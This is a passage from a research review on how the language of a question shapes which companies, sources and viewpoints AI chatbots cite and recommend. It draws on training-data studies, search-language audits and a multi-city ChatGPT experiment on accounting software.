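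With no transfer (w = 0), English users would see Arvela once in 20,000 answers. With w at 0.1, they would see it in 3% of answers. For Arvela to appear in 10% of answers, a third of the weight would have to come from Estonian text, which is a lot for a language with so few pages.

Transfer also works from English to Estonian. If the model relied only on Estonian text for Estonian questions, it would name Arvela 30% of the time and the global brand 2%. If half the weight came from English text, Arvela would fall to 15% and the global brand would rise to 11%. Transfer may well be stronger in this direction, because English text is so plentiful and models seem to process other languages partly through English.

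Finally, suppose the model ignored language and treated all the pages as one pool. It would name Arvela in 0.065% of answers in either language. This would close the representation gap, but Estonians would almost never see their local supplier named. Better transfer between languages therefore helps a local firm only if the model also takes account of where the user is or what the user needs.

The model is crude. Real language models do not name brands in proportion to page counts, as Parikh showed by comparing the brands that models name with the ones they recommend. The percentages also don't show how often each name appears. If the developers kept only a tenth of the Estonian pages, Arvela's share of them would still be 30%, but it would appear on only 60 pages, and a real model might not learn the name well in any language.

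### Whether newer models have closed the gap

Newer models work better in small languages. Burkert and colleagues, who work for the language-services company RWS, had more than 50 models translate English text into 29 other languages and back. Translation quality correlated strongly with the logarithm of each language's share of Common Crawl (0.86), but the disadvantage of low-resource languages has shrunk with successive model releases. Takase and Honda report results on school mathematics problems in English and ten other languages. One Qwen model scored an average of 15 points lower in the other languages than in English, and its successor scored 11 points lower.

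Translation and mathematics are skills, though, and a model can apply a skill learned mostly from English text in any language it can read. Naming Arvela, by contrast, requires specific knowledge. Takase and Honda's results suggest that additional Japanese training text affects skills and knowledge differently. They compared original models with versions that other groups had pretrained further on Japanese text. One such version of Llama 3.1 improved from 53.2% to 60.0% on mathematics problems in Japanese, but from 27.5% to 65.5% on Japanese quiz questions.

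Across all the models studied, scores on skills rose with the total amount of training, regardless of language. Scores on Japanese culture rose with the logarithm of the amount of training on Japanese text. A Japanese model with 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) scored 68.2% on the quiz, while a Qwen model about ten times its size scored 48.4%.

This is not a controlled experiment, because the adapted models also differ in their later training. The fitted line for Japanese text explains only 57% of the variation in the scores. One adapted model barely improved on the quiz and did slightly worse on two other tests of Japanese culture. Takase and Honda, who work for the Japanese internet company CyberAgent, conclude that developers may need to invest separately in each language. If they are right, making a model larger without changing its mix of training languages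 will improve its conversation in Estonian more than its knowledge of Estonian companies.

Retrieved documents can make up for some of the knowledge a model lacks. When Ki, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Where's Waldo?*, gave models documents in two languages, commercial models mostly used a fact that appeared in only one of the documents, whichever language the question was in. The test deliberately excluded stored knowledge, so it cannot show whether the gap in stored knowledge has closed. Żatuchin's August experiment produced nearly separate lists in Norwegian and English, which suggests that large differences remain in practice, whatever their cause.

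### What happens when researchers change the training text

Researchers can get stronger evidence of a cause by changing an open model's training text and comparing its answers before and after. The most thorough attempt involving several languages concerns politics. In *State media control influences large language models* (*Nature*, 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues asked whether text that the Chinese state writes or selects ends up in models' training data and affects their answers.

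CulturaX is an open training collection drawn largely from Common Crawl. Researchers compared its 189 million Chinese documents with about 531,000 newspaper articles based on government scripts and about 199,000 articles from an app that distributes officially approved content. About 3.1 million of the documents, or 1.64%, shared long stretches of wording with these articles, which is about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mention political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%, depending on the search term.

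Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so most of the wording had spread by copying. For English, *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) finds that pages from state media outlets made up 0.2% to 0.5% of a widely used collection in crawls from 2013 to 2020. That figure covers only the outlets' own pages and includes independent public broadcasters, so it can't be compared directly with the Chinese figure.

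Commercial models seem to have been trained on the same material. When Waight and colleagues gave them the first ten words of phrases typical of the state-coordinated articles, the models completed the phrases correctly 3% to almost 10% of the time, at least as often as they completed common phrases from the Chinese web.

To test for a causal effect, Waight and colleagues took Llama 2, which had been trained on little Chinese text, and continued its pretraining on one of three sets of Chinese documents: scripted news, unscripted articles from state-controlled media on the same topics and dates, or a random sample of other Chinese web text. They then asked the resulting models 144 questions about China and compared the answers with the original model's. If the extra text had no effect, the new answers should be more favourable to the Chinese government about half the time. After training on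 6,400 scripted articles, they were more favourable almost 80% of the time.

The other two sets also made the answers more favourable, but less so. Comparing the sets separates the effect of their content from the effect of adding Chinese text. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the one trained on general web text answered yes, while the one trained on scripted news answered no and called China a democracy.

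The effect was strongest in the language of the added text. Among the other languages Waight and colleagues tested, it was largest in traditional Chinese and Japanese, followed by Korean. These languages share progressively fewer tokens with the simplified Chinese of the articles. English answers changed too, but less. This is direct evidence that text in one language changes answers in another, though less strongly. Shared tokens may also help a model recall a company whose name is spelled the same in both languages.

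Commercial models behave as this would predict. Nine research assistants compared pairs of GPT-3.5 answers to questions about China, one from a Chinese prompt and one from an English prompt, without knowing which was which. They judged the Chinese-prompted answer more favourable to the government in 75.3% of cases. For questions not about China, the figure was about 50%. When an AI model was the judge, the share ranged from 68.8% to 88.2% across four models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and was higher for each company's larger model. Results were similar for questions that real users had asked.

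Waight and colleagues then looked at 37 countries, including Estonia and Norway, that are each home to at least 70% of their language's speakers. The less free a country's media, the more using its language instead of English shifted the models' answers in favour of its government. This result is a correlation, and countries with less press freedom differ in many other ways. The models in the main tests are now old, but the team has since repeated the audits with newer ones, and Good Authority, a political-science website, reports that the pattern across countries persists in GPT-5.5.

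The experiment is an imperfect guide to commercial systems. Adding documents at the end of training may affect a model more than mixing them in from the start, and Waight and colleagues say they don't know how closely their procedure resembles that of the large companies. They did get a similar result when they repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1. They disclose on the study's website that two of them own shares in AI-related companies and that one accepted a job at Google DeepMind after *Nature* had accepted the paper.

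They expect an institution to influence models most when it publishes a lot of text on a subject, repeats the same phrasing, and writes in a language that is scarce in the training data and confined to one country. A small study of official vaccination schedules suggests that this applies beyond state media. A leading local company might meet the same conditions if Estonian news sites reprint its press releases word for word, but none of these studies tested that.

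### Recalling a fact and recommending a company

A model that can recall the answer to a quiz question will usually give it, because no other answer is right. But a request for accounting software has many acceptable answers, so a model may leave out Arvela even if it can recall the name. The models that Malthouse and colleagues tested likewise left out Craftsman, a name they could recall.

A model that fails a quiz question about a firm is therefore unlikely to recommend that firm from stored knowledge, but a model that passes may still not recommend it. Parikh found that training after pretraining also affects recommendations, which the studies of factual recall were not designed to detect. The *Nature* study is more relevant to advice because it examines open-ended answers, but it measures how favourable they are to a government rather than whom they name.

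The same method would work for companies. Researchers could continue pretraining an open model on Estonian pages about an invented firm, such as Arvela, and count how often the model recommends the firm in Estonian and in English. Because the firm is invented, the model could not have learned of it elsewhere. Researchers could then vary the number of pages and add some in English to measure how much text a local firm needs in each language before a chatbot names it.

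## Which language's web pages AI search tools read and cite

A chatbot that searches the web ranks the pages it finds and writes its answer from the top few. Language can affect every step. Suppose an Estonian asks in Estonian for accounting software. A search in Estonian would probably find pages that mention Arvela, the invented Estonian firm, while a search in English would mostly find pages about global brands. If the chatbot runs both searches, it may still drop the Estonian pages when ranking, or read them but make little use of them.

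### Turning a question into searches

According to OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, ChatGPT typically rewrites a question into one or more targeted searches and sends them to other companies' search engines. It may send more specific searches after it gets the first results. It may also add the user's approximate location, so a question about good restaurants nearby can become a search for the top restaurants in San Francisco. OpenAI does not explain how ChatGPT chooses the language of these searches.

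Whether a chatbot searches the web may depend on the language of the question. Nguyen, Noorily and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Truth*, sent mental-health questions in seven languages to OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini through the API, with web search available. For requests that didn't ask for sources, the model searched for 19 of 100 in English, and the published percentages imply that it searched for only 4 of 90 in the other six languages. When the request also asked for a list of sources, it searched for 99 of 100 in English and 69 of 90 in the others. The English requests covered 20 questions, but the other languages covered only three of them, so the choice of questions may explain part of the difference. A model that doesn't search has to rely on what it learned in training, and that knowledge is weakest in the languages with the least training text.

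Most chatbots run few searches per question. Peec AI's *Fan-outs per prompt by engine* reports averages of 1.4 searches for Perplexity, 2.1 for ChatGPT and 6.8 for Grok in April 2026. If it runs two searches, the language of each one greatly affects which pages ChatGPT reads.

### English searches for questions in other languages

Peec AI, which sells measurements of how visible brands are in AI answers, also counted the languages of ChatGPT's searches. Rudzki's *ChatGPT searches in English, even when you don't* reports that the company analysed more than 10 million prompts and 20 million searches. It kept only questions whose language matched the user's location, such as Polish questions from Poland. For questions in languages other than English, 43% of the searches were in English, and 78% of the questions led to at least one English search, ranging from 66% for Spanish to 94% for Turkish.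 Peec AI dates the study to February 2026.

ChatGPT ran about two searches per question, so these figures fit a pattern in which it usually searches once in the user's language and once in English. In one of Rudzki's examples, he asked in Spanish for the best cosmetics brands, and ChatGPT searched first in English and then in Spanish. It added the word "globales" to the Spanish search, although he had not asked for global brands, and its answer named no Spanish brand. Because the added word changed the meaning of the question, the switch to English may not be the main reason Spanish brands were missing.

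When Rudzki asked in Polish for the best auction sites, ChatGPT favoured eBay and either left out Allegro, the leading Polish marketplace, or put it far down the list. These are single examples, and chatbots often change their lists when someone repeats a question.

The percentages also call for caution. Rudzki's article promotes a Peec AI product that suggests what content to publish, so the company gains if readers worry about English searches. Peec AI's customers wrote the prompts, and the company has not disclosed which industries the prompts cover, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Search Often Switches To English In Fan-Out Queries*. Companies that pay to track their visibility may ask about international markets more often than ordinary users do. Rudzki is also inconsistent, stating that every non-English session included an English search just before giving the figure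 of 78%. Rudzki did not compare answers with and without English searches, so the count doesn't show how often those searches push local companies out of the answers.

No independent group appears to have repeated the count. The closest academic evidence is *CocoonBench* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a test by researchers at the Chinese company Tencent and several universities. *CocoonBench* tested ten recent models on 200 research puzzles, each in a Chinese, an English and a third-language version, and let the models search Google. To solve each puzzle, a model must find people, places or other things that a large public database names only in languages other than English and Chinese. No single language covers them all. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, solved 69.7% of the puzzles and the weakest solved 33.8%.

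Only 5.8% of the errors that Zeng and colleagues could classify occurred because the model stayed in the language of the question or fell back on English. In 22.2% of the errors the model switched to a language that didn't help, and in 37.8% it tried some of the necessary languages but not all. Current models therefore change languages without being told to, which fits Peec AI's finding, but the test does not measure how often they search in English.

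The puzzles also differ from shopping questions because failing to solve one gives a model a reason to try another language, and these models could take up to 1,000 steps. A single English search for accounting software already gives a chatbot a plausible list of products, with no sign that anything is missing.

### Which pages a search finds

Many search systems use a retriever, a model that converts the question and each page into lists of numbers and picks the pages whose numbers are closest to the question's. In practice, a page and its translation get different numbers, so a retriever can rank pages in one language above pages in another even when their content is identical.

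Park and Lee (2025), in *Investigating Language Preference of Multilingual RAG Systems*, measured this preference with Wikipedia passages. (RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation.) They ranked passages in several languages, translated them into one chosen language and ranked them again. Their score is

score = places gained after translation / places that could have been gained × 100

A passage that rises from fifth place to third gains two of a possible four places, so it scores 50. A high score suggests that the retriever favors the language of the translation.

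BGE-M3, a common retriever, seemed to favor English even over the user's own language. For Portuguese questions, passages scored 39 when translated into Portuguese and 47 when translated into English. For French questions, the scores were 43 in French and 47 in English. For English questions, passages scored 56 in English and between 33 and 37 in every other language.

A year later, a team with the same lead author concluded in *Enhancing Multilingual RAG Systems with Debiased Language Preference-Guided Query Fusion* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) that this was largely a product of the test. The questions were translated from English, and English Wikipedia contained the passage with the answer for 73% of them. No other language in the comparison exceeded 1.4%, so a retriever that ranks English pages highly may simply be finding the answers. The team used a regression to remove the effects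 of where the answers were, how much text each language had and which region a question concerned. For Portuguese questions, the adjusted scores were 46 for Portuguese pages and 41 for English pages. English kept a lead of one to three points for French, Italian and Spanish questions, but overall the strongest remaining preference was for pages in the language of the question.

A chatbot might also search in English because many of the answers are in English. When Park and colleagues translated Korean questions into English, the retriever found 25% of the needed passages instead of 16%, and the chat models' answers improved. But for questions tied to a region, local Wikipedias had between 7% and 25% of the needed pages, depending on the language. Asking for the best supplier in a small country is one of these regional questions. Most pages about Arvela would be in Estonian, so searching in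 English would make the firm harder to find, even though it helps with general knowledge.

After the first search, many systems use a second model, a reranker, to sort the candidates again. *All Languages Matter* (2026) reports that rerankers favour documents in English and in the language of the question, and that together these made up about 60% of one reranker's candidate documents. When the question is in English, both preferences favour English pages, so an Estonian page about Arvela has less chance of reaching the model than when the question is in Estonian.

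### Which of those pages the model uses

A model may also treat retrieved pages differently depending on their language. Ki, Carpuat and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Linguistic Nepotism* by changing the language of one document and keeping everything else the same. An OpenAI model wrote short reports with numbered citations, using English questions from a Reddit forum and documents that answer them. The researchers kept 792 statements after checking that the cited document supported each one. They then gave six open models a statement and the documents, and checked whether each model chose the right citation number. The correct document was in English in some trials and machine-translated into one of eight languages in others.

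All six models did best with English documents. Llama 3.3, the largest, chose correctly 85.9% of the time when the document was in English, 77.4% when it was in French and 67.3% when it was in Swahili. Compared with English, average accuracy across the models fell by about 8 percentage points for Spanish, 9 for French, 18 for Bengali and 24 for Swahili. The drop was largest when the document was in the middle of the set.

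This could reflect poor reading as much as preference, because a model that understands little Swahili will struggle to match a statement to a Swahili document. Two further tests suggest that reading ability is not the whole explanation. In one, which used questions in languages other than English, 28 of 48 combinations of model and language had the highest accuracy when the correct document was in the question's language and the others were in English, so the models did not always favour the language they knew best. Ki and colleagues also gave the models one relevant and one irrelevant document. The models cited the irrelevant document more often when only that document was in English than when both were.

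The experiment isolates the effect of a document's language better than any audit of a commercial chatbot, because the content stays the same. However, it measures citations to general explanations, and it used open models from 2024 and 2025. In *Where's Waldo?*, commercial models mostly used whichever document contained the fact, whatever its language, so the effect may be weaker in current chatbots. But that test used factual questions, and a model choosing five products from thirty has more room to favour documents in one language.

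### Counting the sources in real answers

Audits of public chatbots show the combined result of all these steps. Nguyen and colleagues also tested the free versions of ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above Google's search results. Between June 25 and July 20, 2026, seven annotators asked 20 mental-health questions in English and three of those questions in each of Spanish, Japanese, Ukrainian, Hindi, Nepali and Twi, a language of Ghana. They collected 15,942 citations from 1,140 answers.

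On the three shared questions, ChatGPT averaged 17.5 sources per answer in English and 4.3 in Twi. A third of its Twi answers and 23% of its Japanese ones had no sources. Google's summaries had none for 30% of the Hindi questions. Perplexity, which shows a nearly fixed number of source cards, averaged between 8.6 and 10.2 in every language. Each of these figures is based on only 30 answers. ChatGPT's English average is also unstable because a few answers had very long source lists. Over all 20 questions, its English mean was 32, while the median for each of the three products was between 10 and 12.

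The audit also used two measures of how many citations led to local sources. The first counts sites whose address ends in the code of a country where people speak the language of the question, such as .jp for Japan. The second also counts pages on other sites if their addresses show that they are in that language.

| Language of the question | Sites with a national address | With same-language pages on other sites |
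|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 77.3% | 78.4% |
| Ukrainian | 31.1% | 42.6% |
| Hindi | 11.8% | 35.9% |
| Spanish | 11.3% | 46.2% |
| Nepali | 3.9% | 24.9% |
| Twi | 2.5% | 37.6% |

The Spanish share quadruples because many answers cited Spanish pages on U.S. government sites such as MedlinePlus. All the annotators were in the United States, which the services could detect, so a test run from Madrid or Mexico City might produce more citations of local sites. The share for Twi rises fifteenfold, but the classification relies on web addresses, and nobody checked that the links worked.

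The gap between the two columns could matter a lot for companies. A global software company that translates its site into Spanish promotes its own product in the user's language. An answer could therefore draw entirely on Spanish-language pages and still name no Spanish company.

The language of a question can change where the sources come from, even within the same country. *Does Language Change What AI Search Considers Authoritative?* (Lazuk, 2026) cites an audit by Zha and Chang of 1,920 health queries on Google and Baidu, China's largest search engine, across 12 countries and four languages. Asking in a country's official language instead of English multiplied the share of local sources by about 3.5 to 13.5. Most sources may still have been foreign, since a share that started at 1%, for example, would have risen to at most 13.5%.

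The types of site cited also vary by language. Profound, another seller of visibility tracking, analysed 3.25 billion citations from March 2026. Social media and forums supplied about 10% of ChatGPT's citations in English but only 3% to 5% in other languages. Reddit, where most discussion is in English, made up more than half of these social citations in every country. In Google's AI Overviews, social sites had a larger share in Spanish (20.0% in Spain and 22.5% in Mexico) than in English. The similar figures for two distant countries suggest that language matters more than location, although Profound does not describe the questions. If ChatGPT draws on forums mainly through Reddit, recommendations in small languages on local forums are less likely to appear in its answers.

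Results from an API can differ greatly from what users see. In the mental-health audit, ChatGPT cited 641 different domains in English, while GPT-5.4 mini cited 21 through the API. OpenAI does not disclose which model runs the free version, so a difference in models may account for part of the gap.

### Being cited and being named

A citation is a link to a page, while a mention is a name in the text of the answer. If a chatbot recommends Arvela and links to a magazine's comparison of accounting programs, it has mentioned Arvela and cited the magazine. If the chatbot links to Arvela's guide to Estonian tax deadlines but recommends only QuickBooks, it has cited Arvela without mentioning it.

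Most citations in AI answers about brands lead to someone else's site. *Cited Web Sources in LLM Answers about Brands* (Żatuchin, 2026) covers 167,551 citations about 128 brands in 13 languages. Its first version reported that 85.7% of citations went to sites the brand did not own. In November, Żatuchin withdrew that figure, which he could not reproduce because the list of brand names behind it is unavailable. The replacement analysis covers 131,512 citations about 66 brands in 12 languages, and 82.4% of these went to sites that a classifier did not associate with the brand. Association is a looser category than ownership because it can include dealers and parent companies, and no one has checked a sample by hand. The share of citations to associated sites also varies by system, from 6% for Gemini to 21% for Perplexity, which supplied more than two-thirds of the citations. The data belong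 to Żatuchin's company, Rankfor.AI.

Wikipedia was the most cited site in 11 of the 12 languages, with 3.7% to 5.7% of citations. In Lithuanian, the most cited site was vz.lt, a local business newspaper. Żatuchin combines all the language editions of Wikipedia in these counts and does not report the language of the cited pages, so his data cannot show how often an Estonian question leads to an English page. A University of Toronto experiment on brands did record the language of cited pages.

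In *Generative Engine Optimization at Scale* (2026), 2.9% of 149,912 citations went to the tracked brand's own site, compared with 17.6% in Żatuchin's study. Another 75.2% went to other companies' sites, including competitors'. The gap between the two studies may come from their questions, because a question about a particular brand is more likely to lead to that brand's site than one about the best suppliers. According to the 2026 study, chatbots reuse the same ranked lists for many questions. A local firm may therefore gain more from appearing on one such list than from adding pages to its own site, provided the list is in a language the chatbot searches in.

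The language of a source does not determine which country the recommended companies come from. When Rudzki asked in Spanish for clothing brands, ChatGPT recommended two Spanish ones, Zara and Mango, but cited only English-language sites. English pages can supply the names of local companies that are famous abroad, which helps Zara but not a company without that fame, such as Arvela.

A citation also doesn't prove that the page influenced the answer. A system can read pages it doesn't cite, or write from stored knowledge and add links afterwards. In the mental-health audit, an answer about anxiety medication cited Wikipedia's article on mayonnaise next to a dozen links to the Mayo Clinic. Citation counts therefore show which sites a chatbot displays, but are only indirect evidence of why it named a company.

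### Similar answers from different sources

Li, Guan and colleagues (2026) also compared the two search engines in *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search*. They took 500 English queries that people had typed into Bing, translated them into Chinese, and submitted both versions to Baidu and Google from Milan. Google showed an AI summary for about 97% of the queries in either language. Baidu showed one for 82% of the Chinese queries but only 4% of the English ones. Baidu's rates might differ for users in China.

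The summaries cited mostly different sites. Of the 5,341 sites cited in Google's Chinese or English summaries, 179 (3.4%) appeared in both. Baidu's Chinese summaries shared 103 sites with Google's Chinese summaries (3.2% of the sites cited in either) and 25 with Google's English ones (0.8%). Baidu's summaries differ partly because Baidu favors its own services, such as its encyclopedia and question-and-answer site. The most-cited site in Baidu's Chinese summaries supplied 27.1% of their references, compared with 6.6% for the most-cited site in Google's Chinese summaries.

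These overlaps somewhat exaggerate the contrast. The count treats the Chinese and English editions of Wikipedia as separate sites, and it gives a site cited once the same weight as one cited hundreds of times. Li and colleagues also asked each question only once per setting, so they cannot show how much the sources change when the same question is repeated in the same language.

The answers were much more alike than their sources. For the 331 queries that produced a summary in all three settings, the researchers converted the opening of each summary into a vector representing its meaning, then measured how similar the vectors were, with 1 meaning they pointed in the same direction. The median similarity was 0.79 between Google's summaries in its two languages and 0.70 between Google's in English and Baidu's in Chinese. The researchers warn that this does not prove individual answers matched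 despite different sources, because they measured similarity for each query but overlap across whole collections of sites.

Both results could be true. Thousands of pages in each language explain what causes an inflamed pancreas, so two systems can read entirely different pages and write the same answer. A model may also have learned the answer in training and use the pages only for links. A request for recommendations has no single agreed answer, so different sources are more likely to lead to different names.

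The similarity score could easily miss such a change. An answer that recommends Fiken and one that recommends QuickBooks would get a high score if both were mostly about invoices, tax reports and monthly prices.

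## Controlled experiments on language, location and brand names

On 29 and 30 August 2026, Żatuchin asked ChatGPT the same buying question in several languages over the same connection and counted the products in the answers to see whether the names changed. His experiment is small, but few others vary both the language of the question and the user's apparent location.

### The same question in four cities

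Żatuchin collected 234 answers in English, German, Norwegian, Turkish, Estonian and Russian. Of these, 162 came from ChatGPT's website, over connections in Germany, Norway, Türkiye and Estonia, and 72 from OpenAI's API. He used the website without logging in and opened a new browser session each time, so ChatGPT had no earlier conversations to draw on. He asked each question six times in every combination of language and location.

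The test category was accounting software for freelancers, because all four countries have established domestic suppliers. Before scoring the answers, he listed products for each market and classed each product as local, foreign or global. The table shows how many of the six answers named each product.

| Connection | Language | Local products | Global products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berlin | German | Lexware 6, sevdesk 6, Papierkram 6 | none |
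| Berlin | English | Lexware 3, sevdesk 3, Accountable 3 | FreshBooks 6, Wave 6, QuickBooks 5 |
| Oslo | Norwegian | Fiken 6, Tripletex 6, Conta 6 | none |
| Oslo | English | Fiken 1 | FreshBooks 6, QuickBooks 6, Wave 6 |
| Istanbul | Turkish | Paraşüt 6, Logo 6, Mikro 3 | none |
| Istanbul | English | none | FreshBooks 6, QuickBooks 6, Xero 6 |
| Tallinn | Estonian | Merit Aktiva 6, SimplBooks 5, Directo 5 | Xero 1 |
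| Tallinn | English | none | FreshBooks 6, QuickBooks 6, Wave 6 |

FreshBooks appeared in all 24 English answers and in none of the 24 answers in the countries' official languages, a split that chance cannot plausibly explain. Rewording a question can also change which names appear, but rewording alone is unlikely to have removed FreshBooks in all four translations.

The change is also much larger than the variation in results between users of an ordinary search engine. Żatuchin cites a 2013 audit of Google in which about 11.7% of results differed between otherwise identical users. In his own experiment, nearly the whole list changed in Norway, Türkiye and Estonia.

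### Where the conclusion goes too far

Żatuchin concludes that query language, not location, decides whether local suppliers appear at all. The results from Istanbul and Tallinn fit this, since no English answer there named a local product. The results from Berlin do not, since Lexware, sevdesk and Accountable each appeared in half of the English answers, so a German freelancer who asks in English has a fair chance of seeing a German product. Lexware appeared in all six answers in German and three of the six in English, but this difference has a p-value of 0.18 on Fisher's exact test, which is weak evidence of any effect.

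His own test uses the top recommendation instead of mentions. The p-value is 0.015 for Fiken in Norway and 0.061 for Lexware in Germany, and he combines the two into a single value of 0.002. A low combined value is evidence of an effect in at least one country, and most of that evidence comes from Norway. In Germany, the clear effect of asking in German was that the global products disappeared.

Nobody has explained why English answers included some German products but no Turkish or Estonian ones. Żatuchin suggests that German and Norwegian suppliers may publish more in English, but he did not measure this. He had expected Estonian products to do fairly well in English, because their makers publish English documentation for foreign customers who run Estonian companies through the country's e-Residency programme, but the English answers in Tallinn named none.

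A count of zero also does not prove that local products never appear. If the true rate was the same in Istanbul and Tallinn, finding none in twelve answers is compatible with a rate of up to about 22%. The experiment also used only one question per category, and OpenAI does not disclose which model answers logged-out users. Żatuchin collected most of the website answers one set after another in a single evening, and the three-language comparison in Tallinn around midday the next day, so the time of day also varied.

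Żatuchin's practical conclusion is that a company selling in Norway or Estonia learns little from measurements in English. He also has a commercial interest in this conclusion, because his company, Rankfor.AI, sells such measurements.

### Turkish from Berlin and Russian from Tallinn

Żatuchin also changed the location of the internet connection while keeping the language the same. When he asked in Turkish from Istanbul, ChatGPT named Paraşüt and Logo in all six answers and never named a German product. When he asked from Berlin, it still answered in Turkish, but it named Lexware and sevdesk in five answers each and FastBill in four. Paraşüt, Logo and Mikro appeared once each. ChatGPT began one of the Berlin answers with the Turkish for "if you work as a freelancer in Germany".

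Turkish texts presumably mention Paraşüt far more often than Lexware. If ChatGPT had only named the companies that usually appear alongside Turkish words, Paraşüt should have dominated in Berlin too. The service must therefore have detected the user's country from the connection and used it in the answer.

In Tallinn, he asked the question in Estonian, Russian and English, alternating between them in one session. Russian is a minority language in Estonia, and the results for Russian fell between those for Estonian and English.

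| Language, asked from Tallinn | Answers naming an Estonian product | Answers naming a global product |
|---|---|---|
| Estonian | 6 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Russian | 4 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| English | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

Six answers per language are too few to establish this order firmly. Answers in Russian clearly included global products more often than answers in Estonian did (p = 0.015), but it is unclear whether they included Estonian products less often (p = 0.45). The evidence that answers in Russian included Estonian products more often than answers in English did is borderline (p = 0.061).

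Turkish in Berlin, like Russian, was neither English nor official in the country where Żatuchin asked, although he describes Russian as the only such language in the sample. The Berlin counts follow the same order, with Lexware appearing in six answers in German, five in Turkish and three in English. He proposes that a chatbot names more local suppliers when the language is more strongly associated with one national market. That fits the counts, but Russian and Turkish are associated mainly with Russia and Türkiye, and no answer to the Russian question named a Russian supplier.

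He also presents the Russian result as a second demonstration that changing the connection's location changes which market the answers reflect. This evidence is weaker than the Turkish result because he asked the Russian questions only from Tallinn. Without Russian answers from another country for comparison, nobody can tell which names the Estonian connection changed.

In his results, the effect of location seems to depend on the language. His paper instead treats the two effects as separate, with language determining how the answer is written and whether it is localised, and location determining which country it is localised to. Changing the location of a Turkish question from Istanbul to Berlin replaced almost every product. Moving an English question between the four cities changed much less, since FreshBooks was named most often in all of them and only Berlin added several local names.

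ChatGPT had the user's location in at least some English sessions. Two of the six English answers in Tallinn noted that the user was in Estonia and recommended a locally focused system because of the country's rules on value-added tax (VAT) and electronic invoices. But both then listed five global products and no Estonian one.

### An independent test of location

Chen and Koudas (2026), in *Location, Location, Generation*, tested location separately, with 300 questions in English and 31,200 answers. The two University of Toronto researchers used the APIs of ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. They declared one of 19 cities as the user's location in requests to ChatGPT, and also sent requests to both systems through networks in Canada, New York, Los Angeles, London and Sydney. They asked every question twice in each setting, which gave them a measure of how much answers vary by chance:

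effect of location = overlap between two identical requests − overlap between requests from different places

Zero means location makes no difference beyond that chance variation. For questions that ask for something nearby, such as "best plumber near me", declaring a different country reduced the overlap of the names ChatGPT recommended by 0.22. For example, when asked for credit unions in the area, it named Idaho Central for Boise and London Mutual for London. For questions with no local element, such as "best robot vacuum", the effect was 0.03. In Żatuchin's English sessions, location mostly made little difference to which accounting software ChatGPT recommended, although the right choice depends on national tax rules.

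Through the API, only the declared location affected ChatGPT's answers, whereas in the Turkish result from Berlin, which came from the website, the network address changed the products. This is probably because the website estimates the user's location from the exit IP and passes it to the model, while an API request includes a location only if the programmer adds one. OpenAI's description of ChatGPT search, which mentions adding the user's approximate location to searches, supports this explanation, but Chen and Koudas did not test the website.

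They also found that ChatGPT included the location in all its searches for nearby services and in 48% of its searches for other questions whose answers depend on location. Even when the searches named no place, the search system returned somewhat different pages for different cities. Żatuchin cannot rule out that the website searched the web during his sessions. If it did, the German products in the Turkish answers may have come from a search about freelancers in Germany.

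He could have checked this through the API, which he ran with web search on and off but only with English questions. Asking in Norwegian and Turkish, with search off and the country stated in the question, would show whether stored knowledge alone can produce the same change in the products named.

Other chatbots may not behave like ChatGPT. Gemini's answers depended on the country of the network rather than the declared location, even for questions with no local element. Across countries, the overlap of its sources for those questions fell by 0.23, but the overlap of the names it recommended fell by only 0.07. Both systems tested were small, cheap models, but a check with the full-size ChatGPT model found location effects at least as large. Because all the questions were in English, the test cannot show whether location affects a chatbot's answers more when the question is in another language.

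### Project management software and the regulation hypothesis

Żatuchin chose a second category, project management software for a small marketing agency, as a control. He expected it to have no strong domestic suppliers, so that asking in the local language would change nothing. Across 42 answers in five languages, ChatGPT named no domestic product. It named ClickUp and Asana in 40 answers each.

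The expectation behind the test was wrong, however, because Germany has several suppliers of its own, including awork, factro, Stackfield and Zenkit, and Estonia has Scoro. Both categories had local suppliers, but the language of the question brought them into the answers in only one.

He then proposed that national regulation is the deciding factor. Accounting software must handle a country's VAT, invoice formats and tax filings, while agencies in Norway and Germany can legally use the same planning tool. This is a reasonable guess, but he made it after seeing the results, and it rests on two categories that also differ in other ways. He acknowledges that testing it would require a third category with domestic suppliers but no legal reason to prefer them.

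Market leadership is a simpler explanation. If Norwegian agencies mostly use Asana and ClickUp, Norwegian web pages about project management software will mostly discuss those two, and a model that follows Norwegian text will name them. Regulation could still matter indirectly by keeping out foreign accounting products, which would help domestic ones lead. Żatuchin did not collect market shares for either category.

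The models may also strongly favor particular planning tools. When Parikh asked in English, they named Trello most often but recommended Asana most often. The same preference would put smaller German suppliers at a disadvantage in German answers.

Groceries in the Toronto experiment come close to the missing third category. Asked in English which store has the cheapest groceries, Gemini recommended No Frills in Canada, Lidl and Tesco in Britain, and Coles and Woolworths in Australia. No law requires shoppers to use a domestic chain, so a chatbot can localise its answer without such a requirement. But grocery shops, unlike software, have to be near the customer. Online marketplaces or job sites would make a better test, because they need no local premises and a domestic company leads in some countries but not in others. The converse test would be a regulated category in which foreign products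 lead.

Regulation also doesn't explain why ChatGPT recommended foreign products in the English answers in Tallinn that mentioned Estonian VAT, because those answers included the relevant legal facts.

### Popularity bias in experiments without a change of language

FreshBooks and QuickBooks are far better known worldwide than Fiken or Merit Aktiva, so popularity bias could explain the English lists even if language had no effect of its own. Several experiments have tested for this bias in other ways.

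*Global is Good, Local is Bad?* (Kamruzzaman, Nguyen and Kim, 2024) is an early experiment that tested four models of the time, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, on English sentences with a gap to fill. For example, a model might have to choose whether shoes from Nike, described as a global brand, were fashionable, unfashionable or alright. All four models tended to match global brands with positive words and local brands with negative ones, though many of the correlations were weak. The tendency was mostly stronger when the sentences said only "a global brand" or "a local brand" without naming it, so the models' unfamiliarity with obscure names cannot be the whole cause.

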